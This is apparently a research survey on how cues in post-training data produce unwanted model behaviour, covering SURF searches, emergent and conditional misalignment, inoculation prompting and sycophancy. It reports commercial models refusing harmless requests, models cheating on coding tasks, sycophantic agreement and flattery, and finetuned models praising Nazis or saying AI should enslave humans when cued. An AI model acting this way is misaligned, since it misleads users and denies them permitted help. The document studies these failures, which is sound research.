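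The habit came only partly from the invention questions. When the researchers removed the rest of CoCoNot but kept the number of invention examples the same, the model rejected fewer true claims. The other pushback examples had apparently made it more likely to contradict users in general. A developer who checks each dataset separately could miss this interaction.

This is the strongest evidence for Murray and colleagues' account, because they changed the suspected cause and measured the result. But it covers only two habits in one model family, and the experiments did not repeat the full RL stage. Developers also need to know the cue before they can write contrast examples. Someone who had not noticed the format of the invention questions would not know which true claims to add.

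### Earlier messages and system prompts

Murray and colleagues found that the model falsely denied real inventions less often when other exchanges came before the question than when the question was asked on its own. Every kind of exchange they tried had this effect, including correct answers about inventions, denials and unrelated material. Even ten earlier denials lowered the rate more than a single correct answer did.

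Murray and colleagues suggest that the added text makes the input less like the training examples, which were short questions with nothing before them. If so, the absence of earlier text is part of the cue, and tests with single prompts, like most of theirs, overstate how often such habits appear in longer conversations.

System prompts had a similar effect on closed models. When Murray and colleagues included the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, SURF found fewer failures, and those it found were harder to reproduce. This could be because the prompts add text or because they describe in detail how the model should behave. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

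### Results for commercial models

Murray and colleagues ran SURF on six commercial models and Tülu 3, searching for five kinds of misplaced behaviour. One was analytical replies that ignore a user's distress. For each of the other four behaviours, the table shows the percentage of each model's 75 final search outputs that violated the rubric.

| Model | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics | Unjustified rebuttal | Refusal of a harmless request |
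|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 0 | 52 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 0 | 39 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 4 | 23 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 4 | 24 | 13 | 100 |
| Tülu 3 | 47 | 13 | 85 | 97 |

The developers of all six commercial models have since released successors, so these figures describe an earlier generation.

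These percentages come from a search for failures, so they also don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. With the typical settings, SURF runs 15 parallel searches of 5 to 15 rounds and tries between 27,000 and 81,000 prompts. The 75 outputs are among the highest-scoring. A figure of 100% for refusing harmless requests means that SURF found at least 75 that the model refused, but the model might refuse very few of the requests that people actually send. A behaviour can also occur in a model that scores 0% for it. GPT-5.1 has 0% for unneeded code, yet Murray and colleagues show it turning a list of plans for different kinds of weather into a Python program.

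Comparisons between models need similar caution. The attributes came from Tülu 3's data, so the search may be better at finding behaviors like Tülu 3's. Claude Opus 4.5 may also have judged replies like its own leniently, although Murray and colleagues report no sign of this.

A further test showed that the failures recurred across repeated replies. The researchers took the 45 highest-scoring prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times and sampled 100 replies to every version. Outside the mathematics searches, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, only slightly lower than with the original wording. These rates cover only prompts that the searches had already selected.

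Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected most correct sums of small numbers when asked questions in the form "Is 5+8=13?", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected many. In this example, Haiku replied that the sum was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The error was very sensitive to wording. Haiku answered no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts, but to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" in none of 20. Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in the wordings that caused the error. The cause is unknown because Anthropic has not published the training data, but the error resembles Tülu 3's denials of real inventions.

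Larger models do not seem to avoid the problem. Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same SFT data. All three learned the accidental cues, though the smallest followed them most consistently. One cue was the phrase "Write a Python function", after which the models left out their usual introduction and gave only code. Another was a prompt in Malay or Indonesian. When asked in English how many planets there are, Tülu 3 lists all eight and mentions Pluto, but in Malay it gives only the number.

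### SFT compared with DPO and KTO

Preference training might be less prone to accidental links, because it also shows the model responses to avoid. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with DPO and with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which needs only responses labeled good or bad, not pairs. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets, each with a misleading pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples.

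In some datasets, the pattern was a harmless addition, such as a date in every good answer. In others, it limited the answers. For instance, all the affected mathematics problems had answers between 1 and 5, or the preferred reply to a question about a document was always "no answer". The table gives the three models' average accuracy on a wider range of questions, with 10% and with 90% of the examples affected.

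| Task and pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, certain common words in good answers | 0.55 → 0.57 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
| Mathematics, answers only from 1 to 5 | 0.54 → 0.64 | 0.79 → 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.75 |
| Documents, a date in good answers | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.30 | 0.30 → 0.32 |
| Documents, answers only in the last 70% of the text | 0.44 → 0.32 | 0.31 → 0.30 | 0.30 → 0.29 |
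| Documents, "no answer" preferred | 0.47 → 0.11 | 0.31 → 0.28 | 0.31 → 0.20 |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are more robust in mathematics and that SFT is stronger on questions about documents. SFT is more accurate on documents in most cases, but DPO is more stable there as the pattern becomes more common. SFT's accuracy on documents then falls by 36 points in one case and 12 in another, by far the largest losses, while DPO's falls by three points at most.

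That stability may partly reflect gentler training. The learning rate for SFT was about seven times that for DPO and four times that for KTO, and SFT made three passes through the data where KTO made one. A model that changes less will also learn less of a misleading pattern. Accuracy also measures this learning only indirectly, since adding a pointless date to a correct answer does not lower the score. The experiment shows that a common pattern can do serious damage when it replaces correct answers, but it does not show that one method is generally safer.

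### Effects of reinforcement learning

Tülu 3's developers released checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after RL with automatically checked answers. Murray and colleagues used them to follow several accidental cues through training. Some cues grew stronger after SFT and others weakened, but they generally did not disappear. The researchers found no rule that predicted the changes. The link between LaTeX and SymPy persisted even though the RL stage rewarded correct mathematical answers and invented program output often leads to wrong ones.

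Later training stages can also add behaviours. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traced several new behaviours of OLMo 2 to its DPO stage, including longer replies and a tendency to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a distraction. To build the 378,341 pairs in the DPO data, OLMo 2's developers sampled responses from 20 language models, had GPT-4o grade them, and paired the highest-scoring response with another chosen at random. The model could therefore learn any incidental trait that the highest-scoring responses share.

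OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case from a commercial model. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI later found that the word was concentrated in replies to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which adds a system prompt with instructions to use playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per reply as the rest of ChatGPT.

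The model's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins came from a reward for the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined, this reward gave higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other replies to the same task. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. The prompt remained a strong cue for the habit, but during training, mentions rose by almost the same proportion in replies without the prompt as in replies with it.

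OpenAI suggests that the habit then spread further through SFT on the model's own replies, where nothing links the word to the original system prompt. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and an unusual number with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. This fits the explanation, but OpenAI does not report retraining a model without those examples to test it.

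OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the system prompt of Codex, its coding tool.

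## When the context of harmful training examples brings the harm back

The accidental cues in Tülu 3's data mostly lead to nuisances such as unrequested code. But if some training examples are harmful, their context can become a cue for much worse behaviour, even on subjects the examples don't cover.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a response containing an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the finetuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But when asked about unrelated subjects, it sometimes praised Nazi ideology, gave violent advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

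The researchers measured misalignment with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The finetuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. A finetuned GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the requests explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the intent behind the assistant's behaviour in the training examples matters as well as the content. They also discuss another explanation, that many kinds of harmful behaviour depend on the same internal features. They report that Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training on insecure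 code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which then became active on unrelated inputs.

The format of a question also affected how misaligned the answers were. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models to continue number sequences written by a model that had been told to be evil. The training data left out that instruction, but the sequences often included numbers such as 666. The trained models were most misaligned when a question had the same structure as the training prompts. Asking for the answer as a Python string also made every model trained on insecure code more misaligned, including some that had seemed unaffected.

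The effect is more reliable in some settings than in others. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment through narrow finetuning, but found that it was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

### Harmful examples mixed with benign ones

A dataset with some harmful examples will usually have many more benign ones. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether the benign examples remove the problem. They trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They then asked the eight standard questions, both in their plain form and with a sea or fishing theme.

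With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 4.3% of requests for ways to make money quickly in the maritime industry. The rate was 1.4% for a question about guests at a seafood dinner and 8.7% for a remark about being bored on a fishing trip. It was 0% for versions of all three prompts without the sea theme. None of these prompts is a request for a recipe, so the harmful behaviour had spread to other tasks but seemed to depend on the sea theme. Misaligned answers were less confined to sea-themed prompts in GPT-4.1, which gave them to some plain questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

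Dubiński and colleagues call this pattern conditional misalignment, because the broad harmful behaviour appears only when the input contains cues from the harmful examples. They looked for it in three further experiments with insecure code:

- They mixed the insecure code with ordinary chat, for which GPT-4.1 had written helpful and harmless replies. The cue was a system prompt that told the model to put its answer in a Python string.
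- They trained first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 of the ordinary chats, with the same cue.
- They reused the dataset in which users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. The cue was a classroom framing like the one in the training requests.

| Training data | Model | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
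| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then chat | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |
| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.3% |

Mixing in just 10% benign chat was enough to make the models look safe on the standard questions, but even 80% left a high rate of misaligned answers when the cue was present. Betley and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that a mixture needs at least 75% insecure code to cause emergent misalignment. That threshold may reflect the test questions more than what the model has learned. The results for mixed data also held for DeepSeek-V3.1, including when the training data contained bad security advice instead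 of insecure code and the cue was a request for a beginner-level explanation.

Training on benign chat afterwards was far more effective than mixing it in with the insecure code. GPT-4o models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 65% of the time when the prompt suggested coding. After the benign training, the rate fell to 0.41%, or about ten answers in 2,400. Dubiński and colleagues emphasise that the behaviour persists, but the larger result is how little of it remained.

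Two other findings make this result less reassuring. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) applied RLHF to models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during RL. Misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a few good examples seemed to restore a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the datasets differed in response length. When the researchers removed that difference, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

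The classroom framing had almost no effect on GPT-4o. When the questions were embedded in a code template, the GPT-4o models trained on the teaching examples also gave misaligned answers only 0.4% of the time. GPT-4.1's increase came mostly from some of the eight questions. Legitimate reasons for the insecure code seem to have prevented conditional misalignment in GPT-4o but not in GPT-4.1.

### How inoculation prompts work

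An inoculation prompt is an instruction that asks for or permits an unwanted behaviour. The developer adds it to the training examples and leaves it out when people use the model. Suppose a dataset contains useful answers in Spanish, all in capital letters. Adding an instruction to write in capitals during training is meant to let the model learn Spanish without learning to use capitals everywhere.

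One explanation is that the instruction already makes capitals likely, so the training responses are less surprising. The error term $G$ is then smaller, and each update changes the model less. Experiments on reply length isolate the effect of the gap between the replies a prompt would normally produce and those in the training data, an effect known as window shifting. GPT-4.1 was trained on responses a quarter as long as those its training prompt normally produced. Its later replies were about half as long on average, across a range of prompts. Training with prompts for even shorter replies than those in the data generally made later replies longer.

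The gap explains only part of the results. The effect was strongest when the test used the training prompt, and weaker with prompts that asked for very different lengths. Large gaps also made the model less responsive to instructions about length. In a small test on cheating in programming tasks, all the training prompts gave similar results.

The second explanation is that the instruction becomes a cue for the unwanted behaviour. The instruction appears in every training example, so the model can associate the behaviour with it instead of learning to behave that way in general. Leaving the instruction out then removes the cue, but the association remains in the model's weights.

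### When the inoculation prompt becomes a cue

Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt describing the assistant as malicious. Without a system prompt, the models seemed well behaved. The malicious prompt predictably brought the misalignment back, but harmless system prompts, such as ones calling for honesty or truth-seeking, also produced misaligned answers. A prompt encouraging bluntness had a particularly strong effect. The harmless prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

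A second experiment used 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format, which the researchers also used in the tests. Models trained without inoculation gave Hitler as their name 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with an inoculation prompt, an instruction to play an unexpected character. Nine of them rarely or never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but did so almost every time with the inoculation prompt. Uninoculated models never did so with the same prompt, so inoculation must have created the association.

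Prompts with the opposite meaning, which told the model not to take on unexpected characters, also brought the persona back at substantial rates. The inoculated models seem to have reacted partly to words or topics that these prompts share with the training instruction. Results varied greatly between training runs. With one prompt about humorous role-play, some models identified as Hitler 90% of the time and others never did. That prompt also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in uninoculated models, which makes it weaker evidence for the effect of inoculation.

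How easily the persona returns depends heavily on the inoculation prompt. When Dubiński and colleagues used one about well-known people of the twentieth century, the persona returned only with the same instruction or close paraphrases. Removing a single descriptive word from the instruction could be enough to keep it from returning. Some prompts that did not bring back the persona still increased misaligned answers, so the persona's absence does not guarantee that other misaligned behavior is gone.

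### Predicting which prompts act as cues

If prompts with opposite meanings can have the same effect, comparing their texts may not be enough to predict the result. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, compared the model's hidden states instead. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on several kinds of bad advice with an inoculation prompt. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt.

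For each of a range of other system prompts, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity at the last token before the reply. They measured its cosine similarity to the average activity on the inoculated training examples:

$$a(t) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\cos\big(h(q,t),\ \mu_{\text{train}}\big)$$

Here $t$ is the system prompt, $q$ is a question from the set $Q$, $h$ is the internal activity and $\mu_{\text{train}}$ is the training average. They then tested how well this number predicted each prompt's strength as a cue, measuring the behaviour on different questions. They also used a separate embedding model to compare the texts of the two prompts. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the measure puts the prompts in exactly the right order.

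| Behaviour | Model | Internal similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers | 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Replies in capitals | 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Replies in capitals | 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity may have done so badly for capitals because the test included instructions not to use them, which resemble the training prompt in wording but call for the opposite. Kwon and colleagues chose the layer of the network with the highest correlation, which may favour their measure slightly, but probably not enough to explain the difference for capitals. The results fit the kernel account, in which the model's processing determines which inputs are similar. But they are correlations, and the researchers did not alter the internal activity to see whether the behaviour changed too.

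### Wanted traits and irrelevant prompts

A model can also tie wanted traits to the training prompt. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and nielsrolf (2026) call a trait conditionalized when the model shows it much more strongly when a pattern from training is present than when it is absent. They examined seven setups, each with one trait to keep and one to suppress.

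In one setup, the training replies were playful and in French, and the inoculation prompt asked for playfulness. The model should have learned French, but without the prompt it showed less of both traits. Replacing the prompt with thousands of rephrasings restored most of the French and increased playfulness only slightly. But in most other setups, rephrasing also restored much of the unwanted trait.

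Riché and nielsrolf also trained models with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about honey. These prompts should not make harmful examples less surprising, so if they suppress a trait, a likely cause is that the prompt changed between training and testing. One irrelevant prompt substantially reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code. Even switching from one neutral system prompt to another had some effect. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, however, irrelevant prompts made both traits spread more to general chat, which a change of prompt would not explain.

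The comparisons used one training run for each data point, so individual differences may be due to chance. Some inoculation prompts also instructed the model to do exactly what the dataset taught, which left it little to learn. A low rate of the unwanted trait might then only mean that training had little effect. Riché and nielsrolf conclude that conditionalization explains part of the success of inoculation, but that when inoculation works well, it mainly affects the unwanted trait.

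Varying the training prompt does not reliably prevent the association either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used several system prompts built around an invented token. Adding related cues to the test prompt raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.38–0.51 on inputs like the training data, and from 0.17 to 0.27–0.37 on other inputs.

### On-policy data and reasoning traces

The inoculation experiments described so far trained models on responses written by people or other models. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation also reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in RL, where models train on their own responses. Their tests did not include the training prompt. Anthropic has begun to use inoculation in training Claude, according to Dubiński and colleagues.

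To approximate this setting with SFT, Dubiński and colleagues told GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to answer trivia questions wrongly. They then finetuned one copy of GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers, which is on-policy data, and another copy on Qwen's wrong answers. Training a model on its own unfiltered answers would barely change it, so they discarded every answer that contained a word beginning with "a".

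With the training prompt, 11.6% of the on-policy model's answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% for the other model. With harmless or opposite versions of the prompt, the on-policy model gave no misaligned answers. On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. A further experiment with these two models varied the degree of mismatch in the data. Conditional misalignment increased as the training responses became less probable for the model, which again fits the idea that surprising examples cause larger changes.

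Another experiment tested the effect of reasoning traces, the text in which a model works towards an answer. In a trace, the model might reason that the user wants a wrong answer, which makes the lie look less malicious. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on Qwen's wrong answers and tested it with the training prompt. Misalignment was 18.4% when Qwen had written the answers without reasoning. When Qwen had reasoned first, misalignment was 6.3% if the traces were removed from the training data and 3.1% if they were included.

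Most of the reduction therefore did not require training on the reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the empty markers left around the missing traces had an effect. The answers may also have differed because Qwen reasoned before writing them. Reasoning traces helped Qwen3-32B too, but less.

Other studies add training examples to weaken the cue. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing self-report examples into inoculated training reduced the transfer of misalignment to related prompts in GPT-4.1. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a more direct approach, which puts the inoculation prompt back and trains the model to reply as it would without that prompt. These are contrast examples in the sense used for Tülu 3, but they are easier to write here because the developer knows at least one of the cues.

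### Safety prompts after benign finetuning

Context can matter even when the finetuning data contains nothing harmful. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) finetuned Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K's school math problems and then sent it 400 harmful requests. They varied whether the chat template included a safety prompt (a system prompt asking for safe and respectful answers) during training and during testing. The table shows the share of requests for which a GPT-4 judge gave the reply the highest harm score.

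| Finetuning | Test without safety prompt | Test with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75% | 0.00% |
| Without safety prompt | 11.00% | 1.08% |
| With safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.08% |

Using the safety prompt throughout gave the worst result, though a developer might expect it to be the safest choice. A plausible reason is that every mathematics example showed the model complying with a request after the safety prompt, so the model may have learned to associate the prompt with solving the task. Lyu and colleagues recommend finetuning without the safety prompt and adding it afterwards. Compared with using the prompt throughout, this reduced mathematics accuracy only from 33.5% to 30.0%. They acknowledge they don't know why their method works.

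Using different templates for training and testing does not by itself preserve a model's safety. A model finetuned with the plain chat template gave harmful replies to 20.5% of the requests under another template without a safety prompt, compared with 11% under the template it was trained on. Safety also dropped noticeably when a model was trained with one safety prompt and tested with another.

The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo were similar but less uniform. Finetuning and testing with the safety prompt raised its rate from 0.75% to 27%. Adding the prompt only after finetuning gave a rate of 4.5%. But finetuning and testing with the plain template lowered the rate from 27.25% to 22.75%.

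Lyu and colleagues also added 2,483 examples of harmful requests with safe responses to the mathematics data for Llama. The finetuned model then gave almost no harmful replies to similar requests. They also tested it on 100 requests that began like a school mathematics problem and ended with a harmful task. When the training and test templates matched, it still gave harmful replies to 12 to 14% of these, compared with at most 4% for the original model. The safety examples protected the model mainly against requests that resembled them.

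### Broad and context-bound behaviour

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that finetuning on harmful data changes both a model's general tendencies and its responses to particular contexts. Judging by the toy model with code and prose, benign data could affect these two changes differently. When every training example is harmful, the harm can become associated with features that all inputs share. Training on ordinary chat weakens that association, because chat has those features but good replies. But ordinary chat contains no coding templates, so it does little to weaken the link between those templates and harm.

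This explains where the behaviour appears but not why training on insecure code should lead a model to praise Nazis. The explanations based on intent and shared internal features are more useful for that. In the experiments with mixed data, the cue brought back harmful answers on many subjects, not only bad code. Narrow benign datasets may behave differently because a recipe format does not suggest anything general about the assistant's character, whereas deliberately harmful advice might.

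Emergent misalignment can occur without safety post-training. Betley and colleagues found it in a base Qwen model that they had finetuned on insecure code. The model answered every ordinary question with code, so they had to put the questions inside a programming task to test it. In that format, it gave misaligned answers more often than the finetuned chat model did, though it was often unclear whether an answer was misaligned or just insecure code.

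### Testing for conditional misalignment

Standard safety tests use general questions, often without a system prompt, so they mainly measure a model's general tendencies. A developer who knows what the harmful examples look like can repeat the tests using those examples' formats, subjects and system prompts. After inoculation, the tests should also include paraphrases and opposites of the inoculation prompt. Kwon and colleagues' measure could help developers choose among candidate prompts, but it requires access to the model's internal activity. Outsiders without that access can still use a search tool such as SURF.

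A prompt that asks for malice may produce it in any model, so such tests must also run the same prompt on the original model as a control. Tests with chosen cues also don't show how often harm would occur in ordinary use, because that depends on how often the cues appear. Requests for answers in a code format are common in software, while an exact copy of an inoculation prompt may be rare.

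## How much sycophancy comes from instruction finetuning

Researchers have found evidence that pretraining, instruction finetuning and preference training each contribute to sycophancy. The word covers several behaviours, which may have different origins. Instruction finetuning seems to increase flattering advice a great deal and agreement with the user's opinions somewhat less. It probably also teaches models to back down when a user objects, but base models already defer to claims in the prompt.

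### Four behaviours and their tests

A model can be sycophantic by agreeing with an opinion the user has stated. In a 2022 test by Perez and colleagues, the user gives a short biography that reveals their views on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks a question with two possible answers. The score is the share of replies that match the user's view. These questions have no correct answer, so 50% is neutral.

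Researchers test for deference to a claim by adding a suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B", to a factual question and checking whether it changes the model's answer.

Giving way under objection happens after the model has answered, when the user objects. The user may just say "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", or may offer an argument. SycEval, a benchmark by Fanous and colleagues (2025), uses four increasingly strong rebuttals, the last of which cites a source. A change from a correct to an incorrect answer counts as regressive sycophancy.

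Flattering advice is harder to score because there is often no single right reply. ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues (2025), measures how much a reply protects the user's "face", or desired self-image. According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), a judge model checks whether the reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance, or accepts a premise it should challenge. The prompts include 3,027 requests for advice, 3,777 statements with built-in assumptions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the poster was in the wrong. There are also 1,591 pairs of posts, each describing one conflict from both sides, to test whether a model absolves whoever is telling the story.

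### Early evidence

Perez and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their results as showing that large pretrained models already agreed with the user's opinions and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this. According to other summaries of the same work, RLHF sometimes increased it. The result for pretrained models also didn't hold for OpenAI's base models, which showed little or no sycophancy when the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on them in 2023.

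Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested instruction finetuning more directly in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They compared Google's PaLM base models with the instruction-finetuned versions, Flan-PaLM, on the same three sets of opinion questions. Finetuning made the 8-billion-parameter model repeat the user's opinion 26.0% more often and increased agreement at every other size. Larger models were also more sycophantic. Without the biographies, the models had no particular preference for the answers that would have matched the user's view.

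The researchers then tested the models on 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the prompt included no opinion, all the Flan-PaLM models except the smallest rejected nearly all of the sums. When the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models never learned from the instruction data to tell an opinion from an instruction. A model that has learned to do what the user's message asks might treat "I agree with this claim" as a request to agree.

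Sharma and colleagues (2023) drew attention to preference training instead. According to Yao and colleagues' summary, Sharma's team found sycophancy in five commercial assistants, then examined Anthropic's data on which replies people preferred. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of a preferred reply. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one. These findings show that preference training could reward sycophancy, but they don't show how sycophantic the models were before that training.

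### Scores after each stage of training

Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy in successive checkpoints of three open models: SmolLM3 (3B), OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. In the preference stage, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were trained with DPO and SmolLM3 with a related method. The final versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also went through RL. Scores are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
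|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals (SycEval) | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttals (SycEval) | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttals (SycEval) | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions (Perez) | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions (Perez) | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions (Perez) | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice (ELEPHANT) | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
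| Advice (ELEPHANT) | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice (ELEPHANT) | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Every SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as the same model did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy.

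The 92% figure overstates what SFT contributes because it includes sycophancy the base model already had. On SycEval, OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint scores 18 points below the base model but still has 95% of the later score. For the opinion questions, counting only agreement above the neutral 50% makes more sense. By that measure, Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint has 83% of the excess agreement found after DPO. OLMo 3's has 93% of the excess found after DPO, but only 68% of the excess in the final model.

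ELEPHANT scores are 27 to 35 points higher after SFT than in the base models, and preference training then changes them by at most four points. Agreement with opinions rises by 8 to 20 points from the base model to the SFT model, although most of SmolLM3's increase comes during midtraining. In OLMo 3, the RL stage adds 11.7 points, more than SFT and DPO together. This is surprising because that stage rewards verifiably correct answers, and the cause is unknown.

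Part of the increase on ELEPHANT may reflect a change in how the models write. SFT mainly increased emotional validation and indirectness, while the base models already accepted the user's framing about as often as the later checkpoints. A base model that answers a personal question in one blunt sentence would score low even if it were no more likely to disagree with the user. The base models also received a plain question-and-answer prompt instead of a chat template, and many of their replies were malformed, so their scores in the table cover only coherent replies.

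### Scoring the training data

To look for the source, Yang and colleagues searched for a pattern of internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers. They took 450 opinion questions and recorded the model's activity at the answer letter, once with the letter that agrees with the user and once with the other. The average difference gives a direction $v$. Each training example then gets the score

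$$s = (\bar a - \mu)\cdot \hat v$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activity on the example, $\mu$ is the average over all the training data, and $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. A positive score means that the example activates the direction more than the average training text does.

SFT and preference data had the same average score in SmolLM3 (0.025). Preference data scored higher in OLMo 3 (0.066 against 0.052), and SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3 (0.014 against 0.001). But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets.

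This evidence is weaker than that from the checkpoints. For DPO, the data's average score matters less than whether the preferred responses score higher than the rejected ones, which they did for all three models. The number of examples is also a poor guide to their effect, as the 220 training prompts about Tülu 3's developer showed. The highest-scoring datasets often contain personas and words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly track a warm tone rather than sycophancy. Adding the direction to the model's activity made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 clearly more sycophantic in open-ended replies but barely affected OLMo 3. No one retrained a model without the high-scoring datasets to see whether its sycophancy fell.

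### Gap, push and flip

Most studies report how often a model changes its answer in response to a suggestion. Yao and colleagues point out that this rate depends on how strongly the suggestion influences the model and how confident the model was in its original answer. They separate the two using multiple-choice questions, where they can read the probability of each option directly.

Let $\hat a$ be the model's own answer and $x$ the option that the user suggests. Write $p_0$ for the probabilities without a suggestion and $p_s$ for those with it. The gap is the lead of the model's answer over the suggested one:

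$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p_0(\hat a) - \log p_0(x)$$

The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead:

$$\text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \big(\log p_s(\hat a) - \log p_s(x)\big)$$

A flip occurs when the suggested option becomes the model's most probable answer. This requires a push at least as large as the gap, but such a push isn't enough to guarantee a flip, because a third option could become more probable than both.

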